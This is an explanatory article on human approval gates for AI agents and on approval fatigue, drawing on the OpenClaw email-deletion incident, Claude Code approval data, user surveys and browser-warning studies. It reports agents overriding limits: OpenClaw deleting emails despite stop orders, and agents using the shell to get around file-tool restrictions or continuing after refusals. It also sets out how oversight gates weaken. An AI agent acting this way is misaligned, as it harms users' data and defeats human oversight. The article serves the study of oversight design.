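# Human Approval Gates for AI Agents and Alert Fatigue

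## Approval gates and alert fatigue

A human approval gate is a software checkpoint that holds an AI agent's action until a person allows or denies it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using online services, so its mistakes can delete data or spend money. Most agent products now include some form of gate, but a person who answers dozens of prompts a day, nearly all of them about harmless actions, tends to stop reading them. This is a form of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less as they see more of them, most of them unimportant. When the alerts ask for permission, people usually call it approval fatigue. The problem appeared in web browsers, hospital prescribing systems and airport baggage scanners well before it appeared in AI agents.

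### From request to decision

A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. A tool call might request a shell command that deletes every .tmp file in a project folder. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the request and decides whether to run it. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) set out an order for the checks. Deny rules come first and have absolute priority. Allow rules, which are saved settings that let a class of actions run without a prompt, come second. Anything that neither set of rules covers goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and by how much damage a mistake would do. Under that scheme, reading a file would run without a prompt, wiping a production database would always be blocked,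 and a person would decide on actions in between.

If no rule covers the .tmp files, the harness pauses the run, shows the command and waits for a person to decide. If the person clicks "allow", the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which continues. If the person clicks "deny", the harness doesn't run the command and sends the model a refusal, and the model may propose something else. Many products add an "always allow" button, which turns one decision into a rule for later ones.

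*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses this same deletion to argue for involving a person. Whether the deletion is safe depends on how the project is laid out and how its owner works, and no list of forbidden commands contains that information.

The gate can also sit between the agent and the services it calls. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes such a gate, built as a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents discover and call tools. The proxy intercepts each call, then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. If no rule matches, or if the model that sorts tools into categories fails or returns a low-confidence answer, the proxy asks the user.

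### Written instructions and enforced gates

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an AI agent that manages inboxes and calendars, access to her email. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried it on a small test inbox first and later called the move to her real one a "rookie mistake". In posts reproduced on the developer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026), she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to."

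OpenClaw began deleting anyway. Yue's screenshots show it issuing one search-and-trash command after another while she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and, in capitals, 6:03. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Accounts of the damage differ. A summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the entire inbox was gone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but nothing enforced that promise.

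Yue's explanation is compaction. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the instruction was lost. Compaction accounts for the first failure but not obviously for the second, since the orders to stop arrived after the deletions had begun. Both the instruction and the orders were text for the model to read, and no code held the delete commands until Yue answered. Yan takes the incident as evidence that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

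Many products still rely on such instructions. Wang and colleagues rank the ways of applying a rule by reliability, and they put rules that sit in the model's prompt and depend on its compliance at the bottom. They count 5 of 14 policy layers in production as this kind, including the CLAUDE.md file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the rules files of Cursor, a code editor. Ordinary users can write these rules. The more reliable kinds, which a separate program or the operating system applies, require configuration files or code, so the people least equipped to supervise an agent get the weakest protection by default.

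An enforced gate meets four conditions:

- It runs outside the model, so nothing that the model reads, misreads or forgets can switch it off.
- The agent cannot edit the gate's settings, including its allow rules.
- No answer means no. If the person is away, the connection drops or the gate crashes, the action does not run. Security engineers call this failing closed.
- An approval covers one exact action, with its arguments and its target. The harness checks again just before execution, and if anything has changed, the person decides afresh.

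Some designs partly relax the last condition. Yan describes a research system, Conleash, that reuses an earlier approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments.

With a gate like this on the mailbox, compaction would have done Yue no harm, because every delete command would have waited for her decision. But there would have been several hundred of them, and a gate can require someone to decide on each command without ensuring that they read it first.

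### Where to put the question

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by choosing when the agent asks for approval. Approving each action gives the finest control but takes the most attention. Wang and colleagues note that one request to refactor a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and outside call. Approving a plan replaces these with a single decision on a list of intended steps. The person sees the whole task at once while still thinking about it, but agents replan as they work, so the steps they run may differ from those approved.

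A third option is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The agent works there without prompts, and a person reviews only the calls that would cross the boundary. Huang and Zhou cite Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, whose sandbox makes a fully automatic mode tolerable by limiting the damage. The boundary has to be right, though, and in practice it tends to widen. Wang and colleagues found that each "always allow" click expands it, and that only two of the systems they studied offered any way to narrow it again.

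Software teams can also require approval at code review, a practice that predates agents. An agent can write code on a separate copy of a project, and a person reviews the finished change before it merges into the shared version. Until the merge, mistakes in the code are easy to discard. However, each decision is much larger, because a reviewer may face hundreds of lines where a per-action prompt would have shown one command.

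OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, varied its oversight with the stakes. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, such as placing an order, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks outright. Asking for more human attention when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the three tiers do not by themselves make an enforced gate. A confirmation that depends on the model to request it is closer to Yue's instruction than to a control that blocks the action until the user approves.

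Two surveys from 2026 show which of these designs products use. Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agents up to April. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval at runtime, and 14 support rules written in advance. None labels data by how far to trust it or has a model check each action against the user's original request, though both ideas are popular with researchers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay in the loop. They argue that requests are imprecise, that some of the missing context exists only in the user's head, where even a more capable model could not recover it, and that a model guarding another model is open to the same manipulation.

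The argument from missing context is strong. The argument from adoption is weaker, because the count shows what companies ship, not whether users catch problems when prompted. Wang and colleagues also rate runtime approval as giving a high security guarantee, but they concede that users turn into "OK-button machines," and users who approve everything automatically can't provide that guarantee.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals decide violations without leaving the verdict to a model, and only three of those do so by asking the user. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. When the products did not ask, they tended to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely see or adjust.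 ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action under a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Codex had a model reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools together.

In the oddest case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The browser log marked the call as not requiring approval. This seems to conflict with the claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge an action safe. Michael and Roesner could observe these closed products only from the outside, and the behaviour may since have changed. Their recommendation differs in emphasis from that of Wang and colleagues. They want firmer enforcement that relies less on asking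 the user, because people who feel overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much.

### What the numbers can show

Four measures help in judging a gate. Prevalence is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a filter flags or a reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous.

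In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 20 (0.2%) are dangerous. A filter flags 90% of the dangerous calls and 5% of the safe ones for human review.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is 18 out of 517, or about 3.5%, so more than 96 of every 100 prompts are false alarms. Dangerous calls are so rare that the 5% of harmless calls the filter flags far outnumber the 90% of dangerous calls it catches. In general, with prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision equals *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm term (1 − *p*)*f* makes up most of the denominator. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% shrinks the queue to 68 prompts and raises precision to about 26%, while the reviewer still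 sees the same number of dangerous calls.

The reviewer also has a catch rate, and multiplying the two rates gives the catch rate of the gate as a whole. If the reviewer stops half of the 18 dangerous calls they see, the gate stops 9 of the 20, or 45%.

The same table shows why a high approval rate, the share of prompts that people approve, does not prove inattention. A flawless reviewer of the first queue would deny 18 prompts and approve 499, or 96.5%. A reviewer who missed half of the dangerous calls would approve 98.3%, and one who clicked "allow" without looking would approve 100%. In the second, cleaner queue, the same flawless reviewer would approve only about 74%. So when users of Claude Code approve the great majority of its prompts, they may have stopped reading, or the agent may mostly ask to do reasonable things. Denials are ambiguous too, because people also refuse harmless actions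 that they do not want. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting how many of a known set of dangerous items the reviewer stops.

Research in several fields points to five reasons reviewers miss things. The first is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, as experiments on browser warnings have tracked over time. The second is low precision. When most alerts are false, people correctly learn that the next one is probably false too. Third, rare targets are easier to miss even for someone searching hard, as work on baggage screening has found. Fourth, a heavy workload leaves less time for each decision, and the prompts compete with the reviewer's other tasks. The fifth is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which is more likely when an agent gives a fluent reason for its command.

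Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum catch rate, and many everyday coding and email agents fall outside the high-risk category. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

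## Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, where it can reach files, the network and the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the first version could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic exempted a few commands it considered safe, such as echo, which prints text, and cat, which displays a file.

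The permission prompts depended on the user's expertise. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command and know what a recursive delete does, so Anthropic expected them to judge requests accurately. It did not expect this of Claude Cowork users, whose agent is for general office work, so it confined that agent's code to a virtual machine instead.

Reviewing a permission prompt carefully takes time, even for an expert. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends asking five questions before approving any command that the user did not write: what it touches, whether it names its target or uses a broad wildcard, whether it can be undone, whether it could expose a password or key, and whether a read-only command would give the same information first. Users can also ask for an explanation of a command without running it, or deny it with a comment suggesting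 a safer alternative. If this review took 30 seconds per prompt, 100 prompts would take 50 minutes. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of the launch.

### How users switch the prompts off

People who tire of the prompts can save allow rules. The rule `Bash(python:*)`, for example, allows any shell command that starts with "python". Python can delete folders, read stored passwords and send data over the internet, so a user who saves this rule has removed the gate from almost everything the agent could do through the shell. They may not realise it, because the rule seems to cover only one program and an ordinary delete command still brings up a prompt.

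Users can also turn off every prompt with bypass mode, which they start with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using this mode outside isolated environments.

Both habits are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand as of June. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a rule effectively allows any shell command. Otherwise, about a quarter of active users do.

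Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in a container or another isolated environment, where skipping the prompts is much less risky.

Some of these broad permissions come from the choices the prompts offer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex wrapped the edit in a script with error handling, then offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file in place. A rule for that command is far broader than the task, but a rule for the exact script would be useless because the same script will probably never come up again.

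Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use without giving the agent access to the whole machine. The agent can write inside the project folder but has no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the sandbox as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A broad allow rule takes one line to write, which may be why so many people choose it.

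### What the approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the period or the number of prompts behind either figure, and the mix of people who see prompts probably changed in between, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users became less attentive. In March Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model decides on most actions instead of the user, and users who switched to it stopped answering most prompts. Allow rules also change the mix of prompts, because they remove routine commands from the count and leave the more unusual ones.

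Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve them by reflex. The rate alone doesn't support this, since the flawless reviewer in the earlier example approved 96.5% of prompts.

Anthropic's second comparison is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. The plan figure at least shows that users don't approve whatever appears on the screen.

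Users are likely to read plans more carefully than command prompts. Plans come up less often, so users have less chance to become habituated to them. Plans are also easier to read because they describe the work in ordinary language, while a command prompt may show a line of code whose purpose is hard to work out.

But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer might want a different library, a smaller change or a different order of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene when an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to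 run a risky or destructive command. These answers cover interventions in general, not plan rejections specifically, but a developer could spot any of the three leading problems in a plan.

The gap between 39% and 3% may mostly reflect how often plans and commands have something wrong with them. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changes, a perfectly attentive user would produce the rates that Anthropic reports. To find out whether people catch more danger in plans, researchers would need to put the same dangerous step into a plan for some users and into a command prompt for others, then compare how often each group catches it. Anthropic has published this kind of test only for command prompts.

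### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in the vendor's test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

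The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%, and approved it the rest of the time. Anthropic's classifier, which approves or blocks commands in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so the open questions are about what the figure measures.

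The testers may have had little reason to care about destructive commands, because these could not delete their work or expose their passwords, and they were being paid to get through a coding task. They might have approved commands that they would refuse on their own machines. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. It's hard to say how far these effects cancel out, but even if real users caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41% and approve the rest.

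The testers' skill also matters. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Some professional testers rarely use a shell and might not recognise a command that an experienced developer would. In that case, they would have missed it through lack of knowledge, and closer attention would not have helped.

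Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so it's difficult to tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, then refusing 13.6% of the dangerous ones would show that some of them noticed the danger. But the same result would show almost no ability to tell the difference if they also refused 13% of ordinary prompts.

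#### Did attention fall during the session?

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse as sessions go on, which is what approval fatigue would predict. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late in a session.

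This matters because the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of the testers read carefully, catch 29% of dangerous commands and get through 30 prompts in a session. The other half click quickly, catch 5% and get through 80 prompts. Nobody's attention changes during the session. Both groups see the first 30 prompts, so testers catch an average of 17% of the dangerous commands there. Only the fast clickers get past the fiftieth prompt, so the catch rate after that is 5%. This made-up example gives the same two figures as the study without any fatigue.

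The vendor could have prevented this by giving every tester the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", not how the vendor chose the moment or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If only 100 people received their dangerous command after 50 prompts, the 5% figure would represent about five refusals.

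The decline is therefore suggestive evidence of fatigue, but it could partly or even mostly reflect who had long sessions. This doesn't affect the overall result that most testers approved a dangerous command. Even the early group missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate.

#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. The company has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work longer. It also designed the comparison, chose which details to release and reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. These are reasons to want the commands themselves and an independent repetition, though they don't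 make the result false. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He asks for independent confirmation of a different claim in the post, that auto mode stops attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

Anthropic's own advice suggests that people can catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands they caught in the experiment. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to high-stakes production systems themselves. The experiment may have measured how people behave when they face a long run of routine prompts on a project that isn't theirs. A person who reviews a few important changes to a system they are responsible for may do much better, although Anthropic has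 not published a catch rate for that situation.

### Reports of lost and damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of real incidents in which coding agents misused their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where developers report faults in software, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code was the subject of 97 reports and Codex of 61. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

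Human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision, and a few reports involved both. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so even a user who reads the prompt closely may approve a dangerous command. Fatigue therefore explains only some of the bad approvals.

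There were weak points besides the prompts that did appear. Zhong and colleagues attribute 218 of the reports to failures in the harness and 168 to the model, counting some reports under more than one cause. In 77 cases, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in file tools, for example by reading a forbidden file with cat. In 28 cases, the harness had dropped the user's instructions from the model's context, as happened to Summer Yue when OpenClaw deleted her email.

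These counts can't show whether running without prompts is more dangerous than answering them. People post about disasters, not uneventful sessions, so nobody knows how many sessions of each kind there were. The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds no risk. The full set of reports covers 13 products and an earlier period, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

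The reports do show how much harm a wrong approval can do. Of those detailed enough to judge, 40% described a loss the user could not fully recover from, such as personal documents with no backup or a password that had already leaked. This is a problem for people who let the agent run and plan to step in if something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is writing the wrong code, because the developer can discard the code, but it does not bring back a folder the agent has already deleted.

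### What users say they do

Two surveys from 2026 asked developers directly about their habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Of the 115, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the percentages don't represent developers in general.

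In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could pick several answers). Many said they adjust their attention to the risk. 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% look harder when a request is unexpected. If they really do this, a prompt for a "clearly dangerous" command should make them stop.

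Those answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two groups are different, and Salerno's respondents were describing their own work, where they have something to lose. But people also tend to overestimate how careful they are. Users can only give a request extra scrutiny if they have already noticed that it's risky, and someone who clicks through a familiar-looking box may not notice. Salerno's respondents may have overestimated their own care, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions when asked about attention in general, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully.

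About a third of participants (33.6%) admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another called reading and approving each request exhausting. These accounts support the idea that attention falls with repetition, and they don't depend on how Anthropic's vendor chose the position of its dangerous command. However, participants were reporting changes in themselves from memory, and some may have relaxed because the agent had proved reliable.

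Salerno and colleagues conclude that if people repeatedly approve the same request because they are tired or in a hurry, a harness shouldn't treat those approvals as evidence of what they want. A saved allow rule can also contradict people's stated limits. In the survey, 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files, but an allow rule for Python lets an agent do that without asking.

Refusing a request can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. An agent is supposed to look for another route when a user denies a single command, so the denial often doesn't show that the user objects to the whole approach. Users need a way to make that objection clear, such as rejecting a plan.

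Wu and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked about specific kinds of action. Claude Code was used by 79% of them. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who said this was highest for access to the internet and connected services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

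Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This correlation doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it does suggest that warning developers about the risks won't be enough to make them read the prompts.

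Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings, and access to secrets or personal data. Careful people may simply do both, but a diff also shows the reviewer the effect of an action, which the reviewer has to work out from most command prompts.

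## Browser security warnings

Web browsers show a full-page warning mainly when a site is on a list of addresses known to spread malicious software (malware) or trick visitors into giving up their passwords (phishing), or when the browser can't confirm the site's identity. Sites prove their identity with a certificate, which the browser checks under a protocol called SSL. The check fails when an attacker impersonates a site or when an honest owner forgets to renew the certificate. With both kinds of warning, the browser usually blocks the page unless the user chooses to continue, much as an approval gate holds a command.

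Since the mid-2000s, researchers have measured how people respond to browser security warnings. Some followed the same people for days or weeks, which Anthropic's test of Claude Code prompts did not do.

### Do people ignore every warning?

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people click through browser security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. But people in a laboratory may assume that nothing bad can happen to them. In a later study of certificate warnings, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. In a 2007 experiment on a banking site, 53% of all participants continued past the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Anthropic's 1,053 testers may also have assumed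 that nothing bad could happen to them.

Akhawe and Felt collected their data from users' browsers instead of in a laboratory. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
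| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate figure comes only from people testing pre-release versions. Even so, most people turned back in five of the six cases, so users don't ignore all warnings.

People most often overrode the type of warning most likely to be a false alarm. The list of sites that triggered malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong, whereas certificate warnings often came from site owners' mistakes. Users also saw few warnings of any kind. Dividing Chrome's certificate warnings by the number of browsers that showed them gives an average of 3.7 in about five weeks. A coding agent can ask for that many approvals in a few minutes.

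Someone who continues past a certificate warning to their own office's site may be making the right choice, so these percentages, like approval rates, aren't error rates.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from which warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. A person who turns back from one site but continues to another on nine visits would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's exception was in effect an allow rule for one certificate on one site, which is far narrower than a rule that allows every Python command. Chrome also didn't let users continue to some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, when there was a certificate error, so its figures exclude those warnings. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could account for at most 15 of the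 37 percentage points between the browsers.

Firefox's extra clicks probably don't explain why Chrome users overrode certificate warnings more often. Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. But malware and phishing warnings took one click in Firefox and two in Chrome, and Chrome users still overrode those more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through any remaining steps. If so, adding an "Are you sure?" box to an agent's approval prompt is unlikely to make people reconsider.

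Chrome's data also hint at fatigue. Users continued past the most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were less common. They clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, but took 2.7 seconds to click through the same share of expired-certificate warnings. However, a site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular visitors expect it. An expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to work. Separating fatigue from these differences in expectation requires repeated measurements of the same people.

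### How attention falls and recovers

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) set out to test a theory of habituation, a form of learning. According to the theory, the brain stores a model of something it has seen, unconsciously compares what it sees later with that model, and responds less when the two match. The model fades during a break, so the response should partly recover. A warning that looks different should match the model less closely and therefore get a stronger response.

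In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they rated the severity of 160 images of warnings. Half of the images showed 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each. The other half showed 20 warnings that looked different each time, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers had used brain scans to choose these four variations from 12. Participants also saw images of ordinary software, including new ones each day, so the researchers could distinguish the effect of repetition from general tiredness.

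Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped on fewer points in each image. The average number of these stops, called fixations, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, the average fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, or roughly three quarters between the first and fourth showings. About 0.37 of a fixation came back overnight, around half of that loss, so attention still declined over the week. The brain scans also showed overnight recovery through the fourth day, but no statistically significant recovery on the fifth.

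Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye fixations on it by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week. It didn't significantly improve the overnight recovery in fixations.

A person who looks at a warning less may still respond correctly, because they recognise it at a glance. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on students' own Android phones. For three working weeks, participants visited an app store that the researchers had built but claimed not to control, and installed and ranked three apps a day. Before each download, the store listed the app's requested permissions. Participants had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and were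 warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The researchers analysed data from the 102 people who took part on at least seven days. These participants saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. At the start, participants refused 87% of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, the 55 people whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while the 47 people whose warnings rotated through 16 designs refused 76%.

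Rare targets and ignorance do not easily explain this decline. Forbidden requests were common, and participants still rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7 at the end of the study. The researchers followed the same people throughout, so the decline is also hard to attribute to fast clickers staying longer than careful people, which might explain the decline within Claude Code sessions.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. None of the apps did any harm, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues point out that participants whose warnings changed in appearance also came to no harm, yet refused more often. That is good evidence that appearance matters, but the 11-point decline in that group could still come from learning that the apps were harmless. The experiment also can't show whether people would get used to the changes themselves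 after several months.

### Making people handle the key information

Another approach is to block the risky button until the user does something with the information that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on online workers hired to review games. One game's website asked them to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. Some participants saw "Microsoft" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". Some versions of the dialog made participants swipe the mouse across the publisher's name or retype it before they could install the software.

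With an ordinary dialog, the misspelling made almost no difference. Participants installed the genuine software 63% of the time and the suspicious software 61%. When they had to retype the name, they installed the genuine software 60% of the time but the suspicious software only 32%.

Retyping the publisher's name made people much more likely to know what they were approving, but it didn't make all of them treat it as dangerous. The researchers later asked participants to pick out the publisher from a list of five. Of the 53 people who had installed the suspicious software through the ordinary dialog, 44 chose wrongly, compared with 8 of the 31 who had installed it after retyping the name. The other 23 could identify the misspelled name they had typed, so they seem to have noticed it, but they had installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe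 because they had antivirus software.

The second experiment used a permission request, which is closer to an agent's prompt. With an ordinary dialog, 51% of participants let a game access all their files, and 57% let it store a harmless cookie. Among those who had to retype the permission, only 2 of 28 granted access to their files, but just 7 of 30 allowed the cookie. The groups were small, but the results suggest that much of the extra safety came from people giving up on the request. Increasing a forced delay from five seconds to ten also reduced approvals of both harmless and suspicious requests. Agent users can turn off a prompt they find this tiresome.

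#### Does the effect last?

In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same harmless dialog many times, then replaced an unimportant line with an instruction to click "no". Of those with an ordinary dialog, 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow on a black background raised this only to 15%, although the same highlighting had worked well in the first experiment, when people hadn't seen it before. The figure was 58% when people had to swipe over the line and 73% when they had to retype it.

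*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated a 2014 follow-up by the same group to see how the swiping result changed with the number of dialogs. The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

| Dialogs seen before the instruction | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
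| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

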